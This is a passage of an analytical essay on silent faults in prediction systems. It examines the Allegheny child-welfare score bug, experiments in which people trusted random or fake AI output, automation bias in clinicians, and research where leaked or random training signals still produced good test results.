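The frequency claims that the evidence supports are therefore mostly minimums. At least two of the Boston hospital's 201 alerts, about 1%, failed for more than two years. At least 27 medical information officers had dealt with malfunctions, and at least 77 silent bugs reached users of Keras. Ordinary engineering mistakes caused most of the recorded outages in one large Google pipeline, but the proportion could be different among unrecorded outages. These figures don't measure the share of live prediction systems that have a silent fault today, or how long such faults usually last.

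To estimate that share, researchers would have to choose live systems at random and recalculate their scores independently. The Dutch inspection of the probation service came closer to this than the fault collections did, because nobody had reported wrong numbers beforehand. It found mistakes in the score calculations of one of four tools. Even if those tools had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 80%.

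## A natural experiment: child-welfare staff shown wrong scores

Collections of software faults rarely record what people did with the wrong output, but researchers were able to study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From 2016 to 2019, a fault gave staff at the county's child-maltreatment hotline wrong risk scores. Researchers could later compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, an accident that exposes people to different conditions much as an experimenter would. They concluded that staff had overridden many of the wrong scores. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because staff who gave every score little weight would have produced much the same results.

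### How the tool scores a call

When somebody reports suspected neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the screener a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the probability that a child will be placed outside the home, and a second estimates the probability of another call about the same child. The tool converts both probabilities to the 20-point scale and displays the highest score from either model for any child on the call.

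A placement score of 18 or more also flags the call for "mandatory" investigation. The screener can still recommend dismissing it, but a supervisor has to approve.

Screeners have a good deal of information besides the score. They talk to the caller and can look up the family's records in the county's data system. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners see the score only after entering the details of the call, and that a call and its report take 25 to 35 minutes on average.

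### Zeros in the live data

The tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so the model could score a family with three earlier calls as if it had none. Screeners could still read the correct records in the county's data system, but they did not know the tool was using different numbers. The fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the launch.

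Researchers later had scores recalculated from corrected inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) gives the counts for 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017. It is a reworked version of the 2020 study with the same main title.

| Mandatory flag | Shown score too low | Shown score right | Shown score too high | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
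| Rightly shown | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Wrongly missing | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Wrongly shown | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| Rightly absent | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Total | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

Of the scores staff saw, 22% were exactly right and more than half were too low. Of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag, 69% did not have one. A call could have the right score and still lack its flag, because the flag depends only on the placement model.

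Even so, the scores were far from random. The average shown score was about one point too low. Fogliato and colleagues report that 10% of cases were off by more than five points, whereas roughly 40% would have been if the fault had shuffled the scores. About 96% of the flags that did appear were right, compared with the 26% expected if the tool had flagged the same number of calls at random.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

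De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no decision to make in those cases. That left 11,802 calls with a displayed score.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls shown as mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory. The difference was larger for calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, in the middle of the scale. Staff investigated almost 60% of those calls when the shown score was too low and about 30% of the others. If staff had followed the shown score blindly, the two rates would have been the same.

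The researchers also looked only at calls that should have had a mandatory flag. Staff investigated these about equally often regardless of the score shown, even when the placement score they saw was more than 12 points too low.

Investigators' later findings seemed to support the screeners. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. Fortune (2023) reported that investigators are not allowed to know the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But they could have been reacting to the same family history as the screeners. As with other selective labels, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that staff dismissed.

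### Did staff correct the errors?

The 57% figure is weak evidence of correction. Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 wrongly flagged calls in their nearly identical data. With so few calls, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

A different comparison, however, suggests that the wrong flags influenced staff. In the 2022 analysis, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged calls as for similar calls without a flag. The result (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01, but they took it as a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

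The contrast at scores of 11 to 15 rests on many more calls, but it does not require anyone to notice an error. Suppose a screener forms her own estimate of the risk from the records, on the same scale of 1 to 20, and gives it four times as much weight as the displayed score:

chance of investigation (%) = 4 × own estimate + shown score − 30

If the tool correctly shows 13 for a call and she agrees with it, the chance is 35%. If the tool shows 13 for a call that should have scored 18, and her own estimate is 18, the chance is 55%. She applies the same rule to both calls and doesn't know that one of the scores is wrong. The fault still affects her decision a little, since the chance would have been 60% if the tool had shown 18.

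Staff could recognise many risky calls before they had the tool. In the 19 months before the launch, they investigated about 45% of all calls, but 58% of those that would have deserved a mandatory flag. So some of the contrast would have appeared even if they had ignored the tool.

Staff probably took the tool into account, because their decisions changed when it launched. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the launch, but the share they investigated among calls that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp increase in the month of the launch. The 2022 version selected the calls somewhat differently and found a similar rise, from 65% to 77%. It also compared two periods without the tool, 2015 and the first seven months of 2016, and found no comparable change. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*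 also reports that decisions moved closer to the predicted risk after the launch, while staff used the score "with caution".

But the displayed scores can hardly explain the whole change. Most of the calls that should have had a flag didn't have one, and staff investigated them just as often as those that did. Fogliato and colleagues note that the scores shown for most of these unflagged calls were still fairly high. They also suggest that the tool's introduction may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in the records. If so, the tool changed how screeners judged every call, including those it scored wrongly.

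The calls with scores that were too low also seem to have differed from the rest in some other way. Among calls with the same recalculated score, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score had been too low as when it had been right. A lower score should not make staff more willing to investigate. Fogliato and colleagues think that these families were at higher risk in ways that even the correct score missed. A query can wrongly return zero only for a family that has something in its records, so the fault did not affect families at random.

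The recalculation may also have exaggerated the contrast because it used later records, in which the county might, for example, have named a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, the original scores of investigated calls would more often look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such updates to matter much less than the false zeros, but their comparison of scores does not separate the two effects.

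The study therefore shows that staff did not follow the score blindly and that their own judgement limited the damage. But it lacks evidence that they gave a score less weight when it was wrong, so it does not show that they could tell wrong scores from right ones.

### Later studies of the same staff

Many of the screeners in the 2020 study had learned to assess calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 11 long-serving screeners, 16 hired after the launch and 49 temporary or occasional staff. They compared calls that showed the same score, adjusting for the allegations, the month and the supervisor. Long-serving staff were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was right, and newer staff were 15 points more likely. Overall, newer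 staff followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised their chance of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for long-serving staff.

The newer screeners shared an office and supervisors with people who had worked without the tool, so the result may not apply to an agency where nobody has that experience. It also has the same weakness as the 2020 study, because screeners who always gave the score little weight, whether or not it was correct, would produce the same result.

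After the county repaired the fault, decisions followed the score more closely. In Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis, the effect of one extra point grew from about 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Staff may have trusted the repaired tool more, but the screener in the invented example would also follow the score more closely without changing her rule, because a correct score matches her own estimate more often.

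The fault also distorted a check on racial bias. At the same displayed score, staff investigated calls about black children 3.5 percentage points more often than calls about white children. The difference fell to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was too high or too low, because scores for white children were more often too high. An auditor who knew only the displayed scores could have blamed the screeners for a gap the software had created.

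*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. It repeated the team's earlier analysis with updated data from the county. The tool alone would have investigated 68% of black children and 50% of white children, while staff using it investigated 50% and 43%. These rates were close to the earlier ones, but the accuracy ranking reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. The team concluded that it could no longer say which was more accurate.

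These comparisons used recalculated scores, so they describe a tool without the fault. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. If that figure also came from recalculated scores, part of the disagreement was with scores that staff had never seen.

### Why random scores might have a different effect

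Small errors are easier to tolerate than random ones. In Allegheny County most wrong scores were still close to the right ones, so a screener who relied on them usually went only slightly wrong. If the scores had been shuffled at random, she would often have seen a 4 for a family that should have had an 18. She might have become suspicious sooner, or she might have dismissed the call. The study has too few large errors in both directions to show which is more likely.

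Staff also corrected much less for scores that were too high. At the same shown score, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with correct scores, or at most 4 percentage points less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range. Screeners may find it easier to spot a troubling history that isn't reflected in the score than to decide that a high score is wrong. They may also prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed case of neglect. Shuffling would produce about as many scores that are too high as too low, so this weakness would matter more.

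The result also depends on how much weight people give the score. If the screener in the example reversed her weights, the call wrongly shown as 13 would have a 40% chance of investigation instead of 55%, and a correct display would have given it 60%. People who have little time, or who cannot see the underlying records, may have to rely on the score. Laboratory experiments can test these conditions because researchers choose which scores are wrong and what else people see.

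### Did good judgement hide the fault?

Staff who work around wrong scores protect the families concerned, but they may also hide the fault. After the launch, the share of investigated calls in which the county opened a case rose from 18% to 21%. A manager who tracked that figure would have seen an improvement while most of the scores were wrong. The total number of investigations didn't reveal the fault either, probably because it depends mainly on how many the county's staff can carry out.

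When the fault changed whether a call was flagged, a screener's disagreement usually left little trace. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged call, and those requests could have alerted somebody to a series of odd flags. But the fault wrongly added a flag to only 41 calls and removed it from 1,958. Screeners could investigate or dismiss those 1,958 calls without asking anyone, and neither choice would have looked unusual.

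Until December 2016, the tool could not produce a score if the database held no previous information on the children. Screeners could see that a score was missing, and the county fixed this earlier problem within about four months of the launch. The false zeros lasted more than seven times as long. This comparison cannot prove that the screeners' good judgement delayed the discovery, since a wrong score is harder to notice than a missing one. It is also unclear how the county found the false zeros.

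De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. A screener who had read about three earlier calls would have had reason to question a displayed zero. They also warn that staff might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped reading the original records, which would have made the errors more harmful. Comparing live inputs with recalculated ones would have exposed the zeros without relying on screeners.

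The county still uses the tool, and a later version sometimes gives staff fewer clues that a score is wrong. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, it replaces scores below 11 with a "Low Risk Protocol" label if no child on the call is under seven. If a similar fault lowered a score from 15 to 9, the screener would see a label that looks like advice and have no number to compare with her own estimate. It is unclear whether the tool has had other silent faults since 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing this one, and say such faults are common but organisations rarely admit to them.

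## Experiments that gave people random or wrong outputs

Most of the wrong scores in Allegheny County were close to the right ones, so we can learn little from them about how people respond to output unrelated to the case. In two small experiments, researchers deliberately gave people random output, and many participants found it sensible. Other researchers either told people that an AI system was helpful when it did nothing, or gave clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice. None of these experiments used shuffled risk scores or followed people through months of ordinary work.

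### Random answers from a supposed counsellor

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel (2006) describes an experiment with ten students in *Zdravorazumsko znanje o socijalnim strukturama*, a Croatian translation of a chapter he published in 1967. He told them that a psychiatry department was studying new ways to advise people on personal problems. Each student described a serious problem to a supposed trainee counsellor, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The counsellor was actually an experimenter in the next room, who paused for a standard time and then answered yes or no in an order he had fixed beforehand with a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student switched off the intercom and recorded his thoughts before asking the next question.

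One Jewish student had been dating a girl who was not Jewish. His father had not objected but seemed unhappy about it. The student asked whether he should keep seeing her, and the answer was no. He found this interesting and thought an outsider might see things he could not. Two questions later, he asked whether he should keep seeing her if his father gave permission without meaning it, and the answer was yes. This surprised him, and he suggested that perhaps the counsellor did not know his father well enough.

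Some of his questions could not be clearly answered with a yes or no. For example, he asked whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about their different religions or let them believe their parents had always shared one. The answer was no. He took this to mean that they should tell the children, and he agreed.

Afterwards he said that the answers had helped and that the counsellor had become more aware of the situation as the session went on. He said that most of the answers were what he wanted to hear. Then he corrected himself and said that perhaps they were not, but that they were objectively the best answers because someone inside a situation is partly blind to it. This reasoning let him credit the counsellor whether or not he agreed with an answer.

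A physics student argued more. He had poor grades and hated nuclear physics, and when the counsellor told him that he could finish his degree, he replied that he did not see how. But he kept asking questions, and doubted his own study habits more than he doubted the counsellor. The other students also found their answers helpful and reasonable, according to ReviseSociology's *ethnomethodology social order as fiction* (2024), a summary on a teaching site.

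Chance made this easier, because random answers will agree about half the time with a student who already leans one way on each question. The probability of at least three agreements in ten is about 95%. Students also couldn't check the advice against an outcome, since nobody could know during the session whether the relationship would last.

The experiment had no comparison group that received thoughtful answers, so it cannot show whether students would have valued those more. A student who talks through a problem for an hour may find the session useful whatever answers he gets. Garfinkel was studying how people find a pattern behind separate remarks, and he designed the experiment to exaggerate that process. Ten transcripts were enough for that purpose, but they are too few to estimate how often people accept random advice.

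### A random emotion meter

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, replaced the counsellor with software. They asked people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As people typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved beside the text, and the page told them that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved up or down at random at each word of more than four letters. Ignoring shorter words made it look as if the software skipped words like "the" and "of". The gauge also had a slight bias, so over a whole text it drifted towards the positive or the negative end.

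Twelve people rated the meter's accuracy on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Their median rating was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many called the meter accurate as inaccurate.

Several participants tested the meter while they wrote. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and concluded that the software associated family and trust with good feelings. If each word has an even chance of raising the needle, two words in a row will both raise it a quarter of the time. Typing the same word repeatedly would have been a better test, because a random meter would soon give it different ratings. Another participant added a few positive words to a gloomy text, saw little change, and found this lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive", although a quick response would presumably have looked like success too.

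When the meter's reading did not match their writing, participants often blamed the writing. One said they "did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to think the meter could detect their real mood even when the text did not show it. One of them had written about a mix of minor problems and pleasant events and thought a near-neutral reading would have fitted the words. The meter showed a very negative one, and the participant noted that the week had in fact been hard.

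These participants were judging their own feelings, which they knew better than anyone else did. But there were only twelve of them. Four were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each one to make it more convincing, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Springer and colleagues did not test a working meter for comparison, and one might have been rated much higher than 5. The participants also had nothing at stake in the answer, and the needle had no units, so its readings were hard to prove wrong.

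### Help that did not exist

Some people will credit a system with helping them even when it gives no output. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this with word puzzles, in which people had 45 seconds to unscramble letters. In the first experiment, they told one group that the software would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and another that an AI would watch them through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to their stress. A third group expected no adjustment. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order, and the software never adjusted the difficulty.

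The analysis covered 255 people. Those who expected adjustment after mistakes predicted better performance for themselves than the other groups did, and afterwards rated their performance higher than the control group did. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, and the control group solved 70.6%. The webcam group solved 67.6%, which was not reliably different, and did not rate its performance higher.

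The group that expected easier puzzles after mistakes could have checked the claim, but still rated the puzzles as better adapted than the control group did (4.3 against 3.5 out of 7). The random order may have helped the illusion, because people mostly fail on long words and the next word is likely to be shorter and easier. Kosch and colleagues suggest that easier puzzles after mistakes may have impressed people more than the puzzles that contradicted the claim.

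In the second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, but afterwards they still rated their performance higher with it. People who expected more from the AI tended to solve more puzzles with it, but that correlation does not prove that the expectation caused the difference.

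Later work suggests that a fake AI can change performance as well as opinions. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. If that result holds in ordinary work, an agency could introduce a worthless score, see its staff improve for a while and credit the software. Staff opinions of a tool are even weaker evidence than improved performance, because people in both of Kosch's experiments felt helped by a tool that did nothing. A fairer test would give some staff real scores and others shuffled ones, as medical trials compare a drug with a placebo, but an agency could hardly do this with decisions about children or prisoners.

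### Deep Blue's random move

World champion Garry Kasparov's 1997 chess match against IBM's computer Deep Blue is often cited as an example of an expert mistaking a bug for intelligence. Kasparov won the first game. Deep Blue was already losing when it made a strange move near the end. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built it, says in Foo's (2014) radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead.

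Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the computer and assumed it would never allow a draw by mistake. The writer Nate Silver interviewed Campbell for a book and, according to Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, argued that the odd move convinced Kasparov of the machine's "superior intelligence".

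The bug is reasonably well sourced because Campbell worked on the program, though the retellings depend on his memory some 15 years later. The claim that it affected Kasparov is poorly sourced. Campbell told Foo that he did not know whether his theory was true. Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. Greengard agreed that Kasparov lost confidence, but attributed this to a very strong move in the second game, when Deep Blue avoided a trap that usually worked on computers. Kasparov then missed the draw because he trusted the computer's play.

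Some retellings treat the two moves as one. TIME places the random move in the second game. In Wired, Finley quotes a grandmaster praising a refined move of "defending while ahead" and then attributes that move to the bug. Deep Blue was losing when it made the random move, so the praise must concern a different one. In the better-supported version, Kasparov misjudged the computer because it had played well, and the bug may have had nothing to do with his misjudgment.

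### Wrong advice to clinicians

Clinicians can usually check a computer's advice against an image or an examination. In a 2025 experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays on their own, then saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong AI decisions lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

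An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

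| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The last column overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with working alone, because right suggestions probably helped. Measured the same way, the gap between right and wrong advice in the X-ray experiment was about 18 points overall and 23 among students. This gap may have been smaller because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The tasks also differed, and a choice between two answers offers fewer ways to be wrong than a scale with several categories.

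The suggestions to the radiologists were still far from random, since 28 of the later 40 were right. If only a quarter had been right and the radiologists had still treated them the same way, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 35% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones about 55%. But so many bad suggestions might have made them suspicious.

Because this experiment began with ten correct suggestions, it is a better model for faults that appear after a system has been working well than for faults present from the start. If a score works for a year before a table stops updating or a join goes wrong, staff have had good reason to trust it. OxRec and the Allegheny tool were wrong from the start, so staff who trusted them must have had other reasons.

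*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy significantly below their unaided accuracy. "Ten times as likely" must refer to odds, unless fewer than one decision in ten was correct without advice. If half were correct without advice, multiplying the odds by ten would raise the share to 91%.

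Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls a commission error, or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt, which it calls an omission error. The mammogram experiment put a suggestion on every image, so it provides little evidence about what people do when a system makes no suggestion. Omission errors would cause much of the harm after a shuffle, because staff who work down a list of flagged cases may never open the files of true cases that have lost their flags.

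### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experience only partly protected the radiologists, since even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The 2026 medical-education review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. They also have the most to gain from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which AI improved the most junior readers' results the most, so a hospital that kept the tool from its juniors would lose much of the benefit. In the pneumothorax study, AI also greatly improved specialists' detection of subtle cases, so experienced doctors may depend on it when the image is hardest to judge.

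According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, visual or written explanations of a decision do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The participants in the X-ray experiment saw a heat map and still became less accurate when the AI was wrong. A person who is unsure may accept an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

Whether an explanation reveals a software fault depends largely on what it contains. If a faulty join gives a 70-year-old patient the score of a 40-year-old, a nurse can see the mismatch at once when the screen lists the age behind the score. The nurse can't see it if the screen says only that "age and medical history" affected the result, because that would be true of both patients. The explanation would also fail to reveal the fault if it was calculated from the right patient's data and the join attached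 the wrong score afterwards.

Warnings have worked better in the laboratory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease with the help of a biased AI. Warning them about the risk of error reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. This result is compatible with the one for the fake AI that improved performance despite a negative description, because that AI gave no advice to reject, whereas the people classifying tissue samples could reject a wrong label. A general warning would help less with a fault that begins later, because staff who have read for two years that the score may be wrong, and have found it useful throughout, learn nothing new on the day it breaks.

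### When people stop trusting a system

People can also turn against a system too quickly, a response known as algorithm aversion. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. High expectations can make disappointment worse. Kosch and colleagues cite a study in which favourable ratings from others raised players' opinions of a video game that met their expectations but further lowered their opinions of one they did not enjoy.

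In the forecasting experiments, people saw the true result after each forecast, so they could see the model's mistakes. The students with the counsellor never learned a true result. People solving the word puzzles could tell how well they were doing. In the first experiment, their average rating of their own performance across all three groups fell from 4.1 before the task to 2.9 after it. It fell by about as much in the groups that expected help as in the one that did not, so people had probably learned that the puzzles were hard rather than anything about the AI.

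People who can't see outcomes can still detect a fault from independent information if they treat a mismatch as evidence. Suppose a caseworker is 99% sure that a score works. A working score clashes sharply with her own reading of the file in 10% of cases, and a shuffled score does so in 40%. Each clash should multiply her odds of a fault by four, and each case without one should reduce them by a third. After 20 shuffled cases with the expected eight clashes, she should be about 84% sure that something is wrong. But if she explains every clash by assuming that the system knows something she does not, as some E-meter users did, the clashes no longer count as evidence of a fault, and the other 12 cases make her even more confident in the score.

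Vague output makes such explanations easier, because a "no" or a falling needle can be interpreted in several ways. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Time pressure should have a similar effect, since a person with two minutes cannot read a long file, but this is an inference from the effort that checking takes. The Allegheny screeners had time to read the family's records, which made a strange score easier to notice.

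People who can see outcomes may still abandon a working system or keep using a faulty one. Suppose a caseworker at the invented agency gives up on a score once three flagged cases in a row pass without an event. After her first three flagged cases, she would give up on shuffled scores 73% of the time and on the working model 22% of the time. With enough flagged cases, she would eventually give up on either one.

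## Experiments in which a broken signal still gave good test results

Developers normally try a model on test data, which are cases kept out of its training, before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that affected only some requests, but a test can also miss a fault that affects every case. In research experiments, not live use, models for sepsis treatment and language models did well on tests even though they had learned from a distorted or completely random signal.

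### Sepsis treatment paired with later readings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors treat it with a series of decisions about fluids and drugs. Some researchers hope to improve those decisions with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The agent learns from the records of past patients, which most studies first divide into four-hour windows, according to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025).

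In 2026, Shengpu Tang and three colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that they had found a timing error in most of this research. According to Emory University, where Tang works, each time window pairs a state, which summarises the patient's vital signs, with an action, the treatment given. The summary is complete only when the window ends, but the doctor chose the treatment earlier, so the pairing makes a later state look like the reason for an earlier decision.

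An invented patient shows what goes wrong.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | Her blood pressure averages 58, which is too low |
| 08:30 | It is still 58 |
| 09:00 | A doctor starts a drug that raises blood pressure |
| 10:00 | It is 74 |
| 11:30 | It is 78 |
| 12:00 | The software averages the three readings since 08:00 and stores 70 |

The flawed method pairs the drug with the average of 70, as if the doctor had given it to someone whose blood pressure was acceptable. Two of the three readings in that average came after the decision, and the drug had probably raised them. Tang and colleagues' correction shifts the actions back by one step, which pairs the drug with the 58 known at 08:00.

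If the developers prepare the test patients' records in the same way, those records contain the same kind of false pairs, and an agent that has learned to rely on later readings scores well. It can't rely on them at the bedside, because at 09:00 nobody has the readings from 10:00 and 11:30. Tang calls the performance figures from such tests "inflated".

About 80% of the sepsis papers the team examined, including earlier work of their own, had this error. The flawed agents would have recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, though picking doses at random would probably do worse. In simulations based on clinical data, an agent trained with the error neither raised nor lowered mortality, while one trained without it reduced mortality by 8–10%. Emory University does not specify whether that reduction is relative or in percentage points.

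According to Emory University, developers may have carried over a habit from ordinary risk prediction. A model that predicts at noon whether a patient will deteriorate can properly use a summary of everything recorded up to noon. Using the same summary is an error only when the model has to learn from a decision made at nine, because the summary includes data recorded after that decision.

### A simulated trial with diabetes patients

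Researchers can't let an untested agent treat patients to see how well it does, so they usually estimate from old records what would have happened if doctors had followed its advice. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained agents on past records. Forty-five relied entirely on such estimates, and only three had tested their model in a prospective trial on people.

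Frost and colleagues then compared the estimates with results in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, which US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. They tested three learning algorithms on 30 virtual patients. With the original, irregular timings, the two algorithms that try to improve on past decisions clearly outperformed the simulated clinician who had produced the records, and the estimates were reasonably accurate. With the same records averaged into four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, but the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results the algorithms achieved.

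This fault was related to the one Tang and colleagues had corrected, but distinct from it. Frost and colleagues already paired each treatment in real intensive-care records with the previous window, yet averaging still reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of paired glucose readings and insulin changes within the same window. For example, if the invented sepsis patient's blood pressure had been normal until 08:00 and dropped at 08:30, the corrected method would pair the drug with a normal reading, and the drop would look like a result of the drug. Moving the actions by one step therefore removes one timing error but can leave another, especially when windows are long.

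The simulator may exaggerate the damage. It has fewer measurements than a hospital, and Frost and colleagues chose the intervals between decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Reinforcement learning can also improve language models, particularly on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a maths question, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the steps in rewarded answers more likely and those in the others less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

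GRPO, a popular algorithm for this training, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If three of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If a coin toss decides the rewards, correct and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so training should teach the model nothing about mathematics.

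In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward, each in a separate run. Before this extra training, the model correctly answered 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
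| A selected wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards, which contained no information about correctness, raised accuracy to about 71%, while correct rewards raised it to about 79%. The gain from random rewards also appeared when only 0.1% of answers received a reward, though at a different speed, and disappeared when none did.

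Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a maths competition written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards clearly did better there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Why the scores rose

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly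 half of the gain. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python added 15 points without any training.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because GRPO limits how much one round of training can raise a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to at most 60%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which is above any possible probability, so it has no effect. The random increases and decreases then no longer cancel exactly, and the tokens that were already most likely can gradually become more so.

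When Shao and colleagues switched the limit off, random rewards did not reliably reproduce the gain within 650 training steps. Those runs varied a good deal, with some improving and others getting worse by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 revision gives this "clipping bias" as the explanation.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set, which suggests that Qwen's original training data had included the older ones. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these, while random rewards made training unstable.

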